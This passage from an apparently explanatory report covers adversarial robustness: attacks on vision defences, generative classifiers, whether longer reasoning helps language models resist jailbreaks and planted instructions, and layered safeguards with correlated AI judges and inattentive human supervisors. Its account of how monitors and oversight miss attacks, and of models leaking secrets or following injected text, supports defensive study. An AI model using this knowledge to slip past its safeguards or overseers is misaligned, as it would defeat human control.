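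The largest single improvement to the attack on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax's vote with a simple average, attacking that version, and then trying the resulting pictures on the real defence. This worked much better than attacking the defence directly, so CrossMax had been hiding useful gradients. The dog example suggests how. The winning score for "dog" is fixed at 0, and the middle score for "car" depends only on layer B. A small step towards fooling layer A therefore changes nothing in the result, and the gradient doesn't steer the attack that way. With an average, a small step towards fooling any layer changes the result.

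The defence's random changes caused the other problem. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around a picture and found a surface full of spikes. The surface became much smoother when they held the randomness fixed or averaged over it.

A simple check could have revealed that the original test was too weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes replacing a network's last layer with one that guarantees a differently classified picture within the budget of every test picture. An attack that can't find it must be too weak. When Zhang and colleagues ran this check, the original attack succeeded only 60 per cent of the time. Passing the check doesn't prove a test is sound, however. In one earlier evaluation, the attack passed the check perfectly, but the testers had given it the wrong labels, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes.

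Zhang and colleagues did not test the combined networks or the adversarially trained version, because the inventors had not released them. Those versions may well be more robust, but their published scores depend on the same kind of attack that made the simpler version look more robust than it was.

### Why human-looking changes were no proof

The defence had seemed unusually credible because attacks on it produced images that made sense to people. Changing a blank picture without limit until the network classified it as a cat produced cat-like features. The same attack on an ordinary network usually produces what looks like noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that if attacks on a model look meaningful to people, the model will also be robust.

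Adversarially trained networks often have this property, but a network can have it without being robust. An unlimited attack shows only how a network responds to large changes, and a network that responds sensibly to large, smooth changes can still be sensitive to small, meaningless ones. Zhang and colleagues point out that an earlier defence, ME-Net, also produced meaningful-looking changes and turned out to have low robustness.

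Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own work contains further evidence against the proposal. They got recognisable pictures from ordinary pretrained classifiers with no special defence, just by building the attack from patterns at several resolutions. Using several resolutions can therefore make an attack look meaningful whether or not the network is robust.

### A mistake in the first re-evaluation

The first version of Zhang and colleagues' re-evaluation reported that the defence had almost no robustness, but its attack had exceeded the allowed change of 8/255. Fort (2025) explains the error in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and applied the 8/255 limit to each round separately, but every round after the first started from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The total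 change reached about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four, and could in principle have reached 160/255.

The researchers confirmed the mistake, and correcting it raised the scores from near zero to the 11 and 14 per cent above. They now save the attacked pictures and check them with a separate program. Their second adaptive attack also exceeds the budget temporarily, but it shrinks the change back to 8/255 before it finishes. This is allowed because only the final picture has to be within the budget.

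Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20 per cent on CIFAR-100 for a larger version of the defence. He also argued that some of the successful attacks had changed what the picture showed, which would make them invalid as adversarial images. At a lecture, he showed an attacked picture of a house that the network classified as a road and one of the sea that it classified as a mountain, and most of the audience agreed with the network. But he chose the two pictures himself and gave the audience a short list of classes, which tends to exaggerate agreement with a machine.

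Invalid images are unlikely to explain the defence's low score. In Bartoldson and colleagues' study, they made up 28 per cent of the attacked pictures that fooled the classifier. If the same share applied here, removing them would raise the CIFAR-10 score from 11 to only about 14 per cent.

### Testing newer designs fairly

Some newer designs are still tested with much milder attacks than this one was. *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) proposes training a network one layer at a time, which gives its activity a smooth pattern of variances like the one in mouse cortex. The paper reports better resistance to a single-step attack and to random noise. The PGD results for the V1 model and for Ensemble everything everywhere are a reason not to rely on such mild tests.

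Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that most experiments with brain recordings compare the defended network with an undefended one, which almost any defence can beat. A more useful experiment would add the brain-inspired part to an adversarially trained network and measure how much it helps under an adaptive attack. In their simulation of this experiment, matching the robust network's activity improved performance by up to one percentage point. They estimate that getting the same improvement from a larger training run would take about twice as much computing, so even a small gain from the brain could be worthwhile if it held up under the attack.

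## Does it help to explain the input or to think longer?

Explaining the input and thinking longer both help in some tests, but neither closes much of the gap between machines and people. Image classifiers that check how well each class explains a picture have roughly matched the best adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, but take more than a hundred times as long. Longer reasoning makes language models harder to mislead when they have a clear rule to apply. When the rule is vague, it makes little difference, and in some tests it made models easier to mislead.

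People seem to do something similar. In a dark room, a coat on a door may look like a person until a second look shows that a coat explains the shape better. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) traces this idea to Hermann von Helmholtz, who proposed more than 150 years ago that the brain infers the likely causes of sensory input. In the modern version, called analysis by synthesis, the perceiver guesses a cause, works out what it would look like and compares the result with the input. Nobody knows how the brain combines this checking with fast recognition.

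### Choosing the class that best explains a picture

Most classifiers learn only to tell classes apart. A generative classifier learns what pictures of each class look like, then picks the class $c$ that best explains the input $x$:

$$\hat c=\arg\max_c\,\big[\log p(x\mid c)+\log p(c)\big]$$

The first term measures how likely class $c$ is to produce this particular picture, and the second how common the class is.

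Suppose a classifier has only two classes, the digits 1 and 7, which are equally common, so $\log p(c)$ is about −0.7 for both. For each digit, it generates the version closest to the input and measures the Euclidean distance $d$ between that version and the input. If the remaining differences are random noise with a variance of 0.1 per pixel, $\log p(x\mid c)$ is $-5d^2$ plus a constant, which can be left out because it is the same for both digits.

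| | Distance from best "1" | Distance from best "7" | Score for "1" | Score for "7" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −1.9 | −31.9 |
| Attacked 1 | 2.4 | 2.2 | −29.5 | −24.9 |

The attacked picture no longer looks much like any 1 or 7 that the classifier can draw, but it is slightly closer to a 7. The rule alone would choose "7" with 99 per cent confidence, because the usual way of turning scores into probabilities considers only the difference between them. To reject the picture, the classifier must also consider how good its best explanation is. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, do this by adding a small constant $\eta$ for every class:

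$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{e^{s_c}+\eta}{\sum_k\left(e^{s_k}+\eta\right)}$$

Here $s_c$ is the score for class $c$. (They also rescale the scores, which this example leaves out.) With $\eta=e^{-10}$, the classifier still labels the clean digit a 1 with more than 99.9 per cent confidence. It gives the attacked digit 50 per cent for each class, so it can report the picture as unrecognised.

The distances also limit what a small attack can do. An attack of Euclidean length $\epsilon$ changes the digit's distance from any drawing by at most $\epsilon$. The clean digit is 2.0 closer to its best 1 than to its best 7, so an attacker needs a change of at least 1.0 to make the two distances equal.

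### Handwritten digits

Schott and colleagues built a classifier from ten small image generators, one trained for each digit. To explain a picture, the classifier tries 8,000 random settings for each generator and refines the best one in 50 steps. It gets 99.0 per cent of clean MNIST digits right, about the same as an ordinary network. The table shows the percentage of digits each classifier still got right after the researchers tried every suitable attack they had, including one designed for the generative classifier.

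| Classifier | Euclidean budget of 1.5 | Max-norm budget of 0.3 | At most 12 changed pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 8 | 0 | 19 |
| Ordinary network, pixels rounded to black or white | 3 | 64 | 38 |
| Adversarially trained network | 35 | 88 | 0 |
| Generative classifier | 80 | 8 | 78 |
| Generative classifier, pixels rounded | 39 | 77 | 82 |

The adversarially trained network did well only on the kind of change it had trained against. The generative classifier resisted two kinds without training on either, but failed against changes limited by the max norm. A max-norm limit of 0.3 allows a Euclidean change of up to 8.4 across the 784 pixels of an MNIST picture, which probably explains why this classifier, which is based on Euclidean distance, had so little protection. Rounding the pixels raised its score to 77 per cent, but an ordinary network with rounded pixels scored 64,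 so most of the improvement probably came from the rounding rather than the generative model.

The generative classifier had a clearer advantage on meaningless pictures. Schott and colleagues started from random noise and changed it to make each classifier as confident as possible that the picture showed a particular digit. Both the ordinary and the adversarially trained networks became more than 90 per cent confident about unrecognisable pictures, but the generative classifier didn't. Adding the constant $\eta$ to an ordinary network did not have the same effect. By the mistake standard, this is progress on one of the main weaknesses of image classifiers.

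The researchers acknowledge that attacks may have looked weaker than they should because the search for the best drawing makes gradients hard to compute. But they also calculated that fooling the classifier takes an average Euclidean change of at least 0.69, a limit that holds even for better attacks, provided the search finds the closest drawing. The method didn't extend easily to photographs. A preliminary version classified only 54 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

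### Do generative classifiers make human-like mistakes?

Jaini and colleagues used much larger generative models that produce a picture from a written description. They added noise to a test picture, had the model reconstruct it using the description "A bad photo of a dog", and repeated this for every class. They took the class with the most accurate reconstruction as the model's answer. They then compared the models' answers with those of 90 people on 17 sets of distorted or unusual pictures.

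| Classifier | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen (generative) | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion (generative) | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| ViT-22B (discriminative) | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 (discriminative) | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, trained and tested with added noise | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

People's shape bias averages 96 per cent, and their error consistency with one another is about 0.39. Imagen's mistakes were the most human-like of any model at the time, but still clearly different from people's. ViT-22B was more accurate than Imagen, so a model didn't need to explain the picture to cope with the distortions.

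The last row shows that noise alone can produce much of the shape bias. Adding noise to an ordinary network nearly quadrupled the bias but made the network less accurate and its mistakes less human-like. Shape bias is therefore poor evidence that a classifier recognises objects as people do. Imagen's high error consistency is better evidence, but Imagen also differs from the other models in its size and training data.

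Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, removed these differences by training 11 versions of the same network on the same data. They changed only how much the training rewarded telling classes apart and modelling the pictures themselves. They then compared the networks with people on six benchmarks, including judgements of glossiness and the parts of a picture that people use to recognise an object. The most human-like network was always trained with a mixture of the two rewards. This agrees with the earlier finding that Golan and colleagues' hybrid network predicted people's answers well.

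None of these benchmarks used attacks computed against the classifier. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Diao and Hong, 2025) reports that these hybrid networks are far less robust than adversarially trained ones, and proposes combining hybrid and adversarial training. So mixing generative and discriminative training can make a network more human-like without making it hard to fool.

### Diffusion models under adaptive attack

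Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, tested whether a modern image generator could do better. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. To score a class, their classifier adds known noise $\varepsilon$ to the picture and measures how well the model predicts that noise when told the class:

$$\log p(x\mid c)\approx-\,\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon,t}\big[w_t\,\|\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\varepsilon\|^2\big]+\text{constant}$$

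Here $x_t$ is the picture with noise added in an amount set by $t$, $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction of that noise, and $w_t$ is the weight given to that noise level. If giving the model the label "horse" helps it predict the noise, "horse" gets a higher score.

In theory, this classifier would be completely robust to the usual CIFAR-10 attacks if its diffusion model were perfect, but the perfect model has access to the test pictures as well as the training pictures, so we can learn little from this result about a model that has to recognise new pictures. The actual classifier had a robust accuracy of 35.9 per cent, compared with 0 to 8 per cent for three earlier generative classifiers, but this was only about half that of a good adversarially trained network.

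They then added a clean-up step, which changes each colour value by up to 8/255 to make the picture more likely according to the diffusion model, without assuming any class. One version averages over all noise levels before each change, and another uses a single level chosen at random. The table shows robust accuracy with each version in front of an ordinary classifier and in front of the diffusion classifier.

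| Clean-up step | Ordinary classifier | Diffusion classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all noise levels | 2.3% | 73.2% |
| One random noise level | 71.7% | 80.1% |

The diffusion classifier did well with both versions, so its explanations added robustness that the clean-up alone did not. With an ordinary classifier, almost all the apparent robustness depended on the random choice. Chen and colleagues argue that this randomness gives real protection, but many defences based on randomness have failed against better attacks.

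The version with 80.1 per cent robust accuracy takes almost ten seconds per picture. A faster version, which scores all ten classes at once, takes 1.43 seconds and reaches 75.7 per cent. An adversarially trained network takes about 0.01 seconds and reaches 70.9 per cent on the same pictures.

The researchers used adaptive attacks, but had too little memory to compute exact gradients through all five rounds of the clean-up, so they approximated them. With one round, they could run both kinds of attack, and robust accuracy was 69.5 per cent with exact gradients and 69.9 per cent with the approximation. The small difference is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a stronger attack on the full version. When they attacked DiffPure, an earlier defence that cleans pictures with a diffusion model, its robust accuracy fell from 71.3 to 44.5 per cent. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion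 Models* (2025) likewise describes the original estimates for such methods as too high.

The test used only 512 pictures, so the 75.7 per cent could be off by about four points by chance. That range includes the 73.7 per cent that Bartoldson and colleagues later reached with adversarial training. Even if the two-point difference is real, the classifier is about 15 points below the human estimate on CIFAR-10.

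The diffusion classifier's main strength is handling unfamiliar changes. When Chen and colleagues applied small geometric distortions instead of changing colours directly, the best adversarially trained networks fell to about 5 per cent accuracy or less, while the diffusion classifier with the clean-up step kept 89.5 per cent. People also cope with many changes they haven't practised on, so in this respect generative classifiers seem closer to people than adversarially trained networks do.

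### Larger pictures, parts and three-dimensional shape

A standard diffusion classifier has to check separately how well each class explains the picture, so the computation it needs grows with the number of classes. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), this makes full tests on ImageNet impractical. Chen and colleagues tested their classifier on 256 ImageNet pictures sorted into nine broad groups. It got 58.4 per cent right under attack, compared with 56.6 per cent for the best adversarially trained network, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

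Recent work has therefore mostly borrowed from generative models without using them to make the final decision. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* describes adversarial training that also makes a classifier's internal activity resemble a diffusion model's, and reports better robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) tests a less computationally demanding approach, in which a small classifier uses features from inside a diffusion model. By contrast, *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) uses full generative classifiers for images and text. They performed better than discriminative ones when the test data differed from the training data, but this doesn't show that they resist adversarial attacks.

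Other researchers build knowledge about objects into the classifier. Some psychologists think that people recognise an object by its parts and how they fit together. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, had 50 people spend about 8,000 hours marking the parts of objects in ImageNet photographs. The collection has 100 photographs for each of the thousand classes. The researchers used them to train a program that labelled parts in the remaining training pictures, then trained a classifier to identify parts as well as whole objects. The layers that identify parts are needed only during training, so they don't slow the finished classifier.

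Combined with adversarial training, learning about parts made the classifier more robust than strong adversarially trained networks, both to the attacks used in training and to others. It also made the classifier match human vision more closely. The comparison shows that learning about parts can add to adversarial training, but doesn't show that it can replace adversarial training. Li and colleagues warn that an earlier part-based classifier may have looked more robust than it was because one of its steps blocks gradients.

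*Neural Textured Deformable Meshes for Robust Analysis-by-Synthesis* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to the original idea of analysis by synthesis by modelling an object's three-dimensional shape as a flexible surface. To interpret a photograph, the program adjusts the object's shape and the camera's position until the features it predicts match those in the photograph. It was much more robust than conventional networks when something hid part of the object or the pictures came from an unfamiliar source. An attack could still alter the features the program tries to match, so these results don't show how well it would resist one.

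### Giving a language model longer to reason

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and its user or developer can often control how many. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested longer reasoning as a defence on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models from OpenAI. They did not train the models specifically against the attacks.

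Longer reasoning helped most when the task had a clear right answer, such as solving a sum while ignoring a marked block of text. For an attack of fixed strength, the success rate often fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning helped much less with requests for potentially harmful information, where even people often disagreed about whether an answer broke the rules. The researchers compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more reliably with more time but can't make a vague law clear.

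Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's content rules, without knowing which of five levels of reasoning it was using. They stopped at each level once they had 20 successful prompts, and the researchers then tried those prompts at the other four levels.

| Amount of reasoning | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
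| Success rate of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest level of reasoning roughly doubled the effort people needed to beat the model, but they still succeeded at every level. The three middle levels were about equally hard to beat directly, and the three highest resisted prompts found at other levels about equally well, so the benefit of more reasoning may have been levelling off.

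In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) extended the tests to 12 smaller open models. They varied the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens and counted how often each model behaved safely.

| Task | Final answer only | Reasoning also counted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore unrelated instructions in a document | Rose from 35% to 75% for QwQ-32B | Fell from 90% to below 20% for R1-Qwen-14B |
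| Keep a secret | Rose from 60% to 80% for QwQ-32B | Fell by roughly 60% for R1-Qwen-14B |
| Refuse harmful requests | Stayed near 70% for Qwen3-8B | Fell by 20–40% across models |

The right-hand column matters if an attacker can read the reasoning, because every extra token is another chance to reveal something. If each token carries a risk $p$, the chance of at least one leak in $L$ tokens is:

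$$1-(1-p)^L$$

If each token carries a one in 10,000 risk of a leak, the chance of a leak is 1 per cent over 100 tokens and 80 per cent over 16,000. For a secret, one leak is enough to cause harm. But a model that repeats a planted instruction in its reasoning and then decides to ignore it has behaved correctly, so that part of the table overstates the danger. Hiding the reasoning doesn't always solve the problem, because some models can use outside tools before they give a final answer.

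### When longer reasoning makes things worse

In some tests, reasoning made the final answer worse too. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) reports on models that had to use a reference text containing stray phrases that looked like instructions. Larger models could be more easily distracted by these phrases than smaller ones. Reasoning increased the distraction in models that use all their parameters for every token, across a wide range of sizes. It helped only in large models that use a fraction of their parameters at a time. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes other tasks on which longer reasoning lowered accuracy and may have strengthened a model's faulty habits. A web-browsing agent also fell for deceptive pages more often when it had a higher reasoning limit.

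Zaremba and colleagues found that, at a given reasoning setting, attacks usually succeeded more often in the 5 per cent of cases where a model reasoned for longest than in typical cases. Long reasoning may not have caused those failures, since a confusing input could both lengthen the reasoning and lead to a wrong answer. Still, an unusually long chain of reasoning isn't a sign that the model has checked its answer carefully.

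*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers a partial explanation for the mixed results. It proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. In its experiments, reasoning helped most in models that were already fairly robust, and differences in model size didn't explain this. Some training on attacked data should therefore make later reasoning more useful. If this is right, it is better to add reasoning to adversarial training than to replace adversarial training with it.

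### Is it human-like thinking or just more computing?

Extra computing alone isn't enough to make a generative classifier robust. Chen and colleagues trained a version of their diffusion network to tell classes apart rather than to remove noise. It got 82.5 per cent of clean test pictures right, but its robust accuracy was zero. With an ordinary classifier, the version of the clean-up step that averaged over all noise levels took 25 times as long as the random version but was far less robust.

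What the network had learned evidently mattered more than how long it ran. But the method isn't necessarily human-like. Jaini and colleagues doubt that people model what they see by removing noise, although a brain might reach a similar representation another way. Also, the most human-like networks in Chang Ortega and colleagues' experiment were hybrids, whereas the robust diffusion classifier relied on a purely generative model.

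The extra computing does matter for language models, because robustness often improved when researchers increased only the amount of reasoning. But the benefit also depends on what the model can use the extra computing for. Wu and colleagues attribute the gains against planted instructions mainly to their prompts, which explicitly told the models not to follow other instructions in the document. Longer reasoning gave the models more chance to find that rule and apply it. The same limit appeared in Go, where deeper search often relied on a network that had already evaluated the position wrongly.

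It isn't clear that people gain much from extra time either, since Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's altered photographs worked about as well after 800 milliseconds as after 100. The studies of reasoning models show that longer reasoning can make an attacker's job harder, but they didn't test people on the same tasks, so we can't tell from them how much of the gap with people it closes.

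## What does this mean for error correction and layered defence?

If no single component is robust, safety has to come from combining components and correcting the mistakes that still get through. Combining them works well when they fail on different inputs, but AI judges often make the same mistakes, and people tend to trust the machines they are checking. Correction works when somebody notices a mistake in time to undo it. Both are much less effective against an attacker with unlimited attempts.

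### What a second layer adds

AI developers increasingly use several safeguards at once, an approach known as defence in depth. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes four layers. Developers train the model to behave safely, filter what goes in and out of it, and monitor how people use it after release. The fourth layer is society's ability to resist harm and recover from it.

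Suppose that two layers each miss 10 per cent of attacks, and that an attack succeeds only if both miss it. If the misses are independent, the joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If they are correlated, it is higher:

$$P(\text{both miss})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the layers' miss rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. With $\rho=0.5$, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5 per cent, so the second layer gives half the benefit that an independent layer would. With $\rho=1$, both layers miss the same attacks and the second adds nothing.

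An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is:

$$1-(1-q)^N$$

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) uses this formula with $q=p^n$, for $n$ independent layers that each miss a share $p$ of attacks.

| Defence | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
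|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 10% | 27% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| Two layers, correlation 0.5 | 5.5% | 16% | 43% | 99.7% |
| Two independent layers | 1% | 3% | 10% | 63% |

Over 100 attempts, the correlated second layer makes almost no difference, and even with the independent one, at least one attempt will probably get through. Keeping that risk below 1 per cent would take four independent layers of this quality.

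Real safeguards are in a similar range. According to Bengio and colleagues, sophisticated attackers in 2025 could get past leading models' safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed 6.7 per cent of the time, and at least one of 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme example. Ten independent layers that each fail 10 per cent of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases, but ten perfectly correlated layers would all fail together 10 per cent of the time. They compared seven techniques for making AI safe and tentatively concluded that many would fail under the same conditions. They argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions from the others, even if it fails more often.

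Extra layers also cause more false alarms. If two independent layers each block 5 per cent of harmless requests, together they block 9.75 per cent. Developers therefore can't keep adding strict layers without making the system less useful.

### Votes among judges

A majority vote causes fewer false alarms because no single judge can block a request. If three independent judges are each wrong with probability $p$, the majority is wrong with probability:

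$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3$$

When $p=0.1$, the majority of three independent judges is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time (0.027 + 0.001). Three identical judges always vote the same way, so their majority is still wrong 10 per cent of the time. If the judges acted as copies of one another in half of all cases and independently in the rest, the error would be 6.4 per cent.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often AI judges make the same mistakes when choosing the better of two responses. They converted the average correlation between the judges' errors, $\bar\rho$, into an effective number of judges:

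$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Their main group contained five small models, each used with two different prompts. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges supplied about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than five independent ones, because the formula levels off at $1/\bar\rho$. (The effective number describes how much information the votes contain, not how accurate the majority will be.)

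More capable judges made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes overlapped more. Three leading models from different companies were right 92 per cent of the time on average, with an error correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their majority vote was right 93.3 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have reached about 98 per cent.

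*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models share more errors, as do models from the same developer. But in Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as three models from one company. Using judges from several companies may therefore add less independence than it seems to.

Adding five weaker judges to a group of six leading ones doubled the effective number, from 1.9 to 3.8. But on the same questions, the mixed group's vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the three leading models alone. On a second set of questions, the mixed group did best. A judge has to be reasonably accurate as well as independent to improve a vote.

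People with similar training also make similar mistakes in the same difficult places. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who found that programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. The paper also describes a recent study of programs written by twelve AI models, in which a vote among five programs achieved less than half the improvement that would have been possible if their failures had been independent.

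### Combining different kinds of layer

Layers that work in different ways may share fewer mistakes. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this on 560 actions that a safeguard should stop an AI agent from taking. One layer was a set of 174 rules that check the text of a proposed action for dangerous patterns. The others were language models that judged the action.

| Pair of layers | Joint misses expected if independent | Joint misses observed |
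|---|---|---|
| Rules and one AI judge | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Each of the two AI judges missed 10.5 per cent of the actions on its own, and the correlation between their misses was about 0.43. The rules missed more, at 13.4 per cent, but pairing a judge with the rules worked much better than pairing it with the other judge. Yang found no sign of correlation between the rules' misses and the judges', although the data were too limited to establish that they were independent.

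A layer's own miss rate was a poor guide to how much it added to the other layers. An extra pack of rules lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent, counting referrals to a human as misses, but it caught nothing that any group of three AI judges had let through. The rules missed 53 per cent of dangerous actions in a collection about cloud computing and other areas they weren't written for, so their independence helped much less there.

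Layers with different designs can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge and found that their errors were correlated, so adding the second judge after the first added little. Anyone building a layered defence therefore has to measure how often the whole combination fails, because that rate can't be calculated from separate scores for each layer.

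### An attacker who targets the whole system

Even a measurement of the whole combination can mislead if it uses ordinary inputs. Let $m_1(x)$ be 1 if the first layer misses a harmful input $x$ and 0 if it catches it, and define $m_2(x)$ in the same way for the second layer. A test on a fixed collection estimates the average on the left, but a capable attacker looks for the maximum on the right:

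$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[m_1(x)\,m_2(x)\big]\qquad\qquad \max_x\; m_1(x)\,m_2(x)$$

If two layers fail independently and each misses 10 per cent of harmful inputs, about 1 per cent will get past both, or 10,000 in a million. The failure rate for those inputs is 100 per cent, so an attacker who finds one can reuse it until somebody changes the system. Independence makes such inputs rarer, which may make them harder to find, but doesn't remove them.

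Yang warns that defence layers that fail almost independently on a fixed collection of inputs may still fail together against an attack aimed at inputs they all miss. In vision, Fort and Lakshminarayanan's brain-inspired defence, which took a vote across many layers of a network, lost most of its robust accuracy when researchers attacked it as a whole.

The same caution applies to one of the best recent results. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check on the actions of the company's programming agent. In an outside test with the check switched on, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models. But the testers had optimised the attacks against an older model, so this was a transfer test. The newer models also resisted almost all the attacks without the check, so there were few left for it to stop.

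The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes progress on the worst-case robustness of general-purpose AI as slow. Sandboxing, one of the safeguards the report covers, is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't have to judge the input. It limits what an agent can do, for example by preventing it from editing certain files. Even an input that fools every system that judges it can't make the agent change a file it has no access to, provided the sandbox itself is secure. However, some agents have to act directly in the world to be useful.

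### People as an extra layer

People seem well suited to be an extra layer of defence because they notice many mistakes that machines make. Whether they help depends on how many of the machine's misses they catch, which Anthropic measured for its programming agent. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, the agent asked permission to run a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. An automated check judged the same commands.

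| | Person blocked the command | Person approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the check caught 89 per cent. Using both would have raised the total only to 89.6 per cent, mainly because the testers missed so many. Correlation mattered less, since independent failures would have produced about 100 joint misses, close to the 110 observed. The testers blocked about 17 per cent of the commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests.

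Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers might have been more careful with their own code. But its customers also approve 97 per cent of requests to run a single action. They reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, however. This suggests that people pay more attention to occasional, larger decisions, although plans may also contain more to object to.

People miss errors even when they have time to investigate. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six programming tasks to complete with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the supplied tests didn't reveal. Participants fixed 28 per cent of these mistakes in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how their first programs had done. When they missed a mistake, they still rated their confidence at least 4 out of 5 in 79 per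 cent of cases.

A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. When a task with a hidden mistake came straight after one with failed tests, participants fixed the mistake in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. The samples are small, but they give reason to doubt that an occasional alarm will keep a supervisor alert.

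### Supervising an agent on deceptive websites

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether supervision protects people and agents from dark patterns. They built 16 websites, each with a different trick, and recruited 22 people. Each person did eight tasks alone and watched a recording of Operator, a web-browsing agent from OpenAI, doing the other eight. Participants could pause the recording, approve the agent's actions by letting it continue, or skip the rest if they disagreed. The researchers chose Operator because it had avoided the most tricks of the six agents they had tested.

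On average across the 16 tricks, people avoided the trick 72 per cent of the time when working alone and 85 per cent when supervising. People did better when supervising on ten tricks and worse on two, and everyone avoided the other four in both conditions. With only about 11 people per trick in each condition, the results for individual tricks are rough. The largest improvement was for boxes the site had already ticked, which 33 per cent of people avoided when working alone and 80 per cent when supervising.

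The average makes the human contribution look larger than it was, because Operator had avoided 11 of the tricks without help and had stopped to ask the user what to do on the other five. People supervising it avoided those five tricks 54 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent when working alone, but they still often gave the wrong answer when the agent left the decision to them. Part of the benefit also came from people avoiding tricks by abandoning the task whenever the agent did something unexpected.

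The interviews and questionnaires revealed several costs:

- People concentrated on whatever the agent was doing and overlooked the rest of the page. They reported not noticing any manipulation in 66 per cent of supervised tasks, compared with 59 per cent when working alone.
- Eight people described switching back and forth between the agent's written plan and its actions, and missing some of the actions as a result.
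- Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which took attention away from judging the website.
- People felt they had less control, especially when the agent chose between several reasonable products without asking.

The agent's choices direct people's attention, so a supervisor's mistakes are not independent of the agent's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias, people's tendency to trust a system more than they should, and adds that human review is often impractical when decisions are fast or numerous. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis*, point out that earlier research usually tested people and machines separately. Of 9,275 papers on adversarial inputs, they found only nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors.

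### Will people still help as models improve?

A human layer may become less valuable as models become more robust. Suppose a weak model misses 10 per cent of attacks and people catch nine-tenths of those, so 1 per cent get through. A better model might miss only 2 per cent, but if people catch just half of those, 1 per cent still get through and the combination is no safer.

Some evidence for this comes from vision, where attacks computed on adversarially trained networks are the most likely to change people's answers too. Nobody has measured how the overlap between human and machine errors changes as language models or agents improve. Testing people on the attacks that get past each new model would show whether human review still catches any of them.

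### Why agents that review one another can still fail

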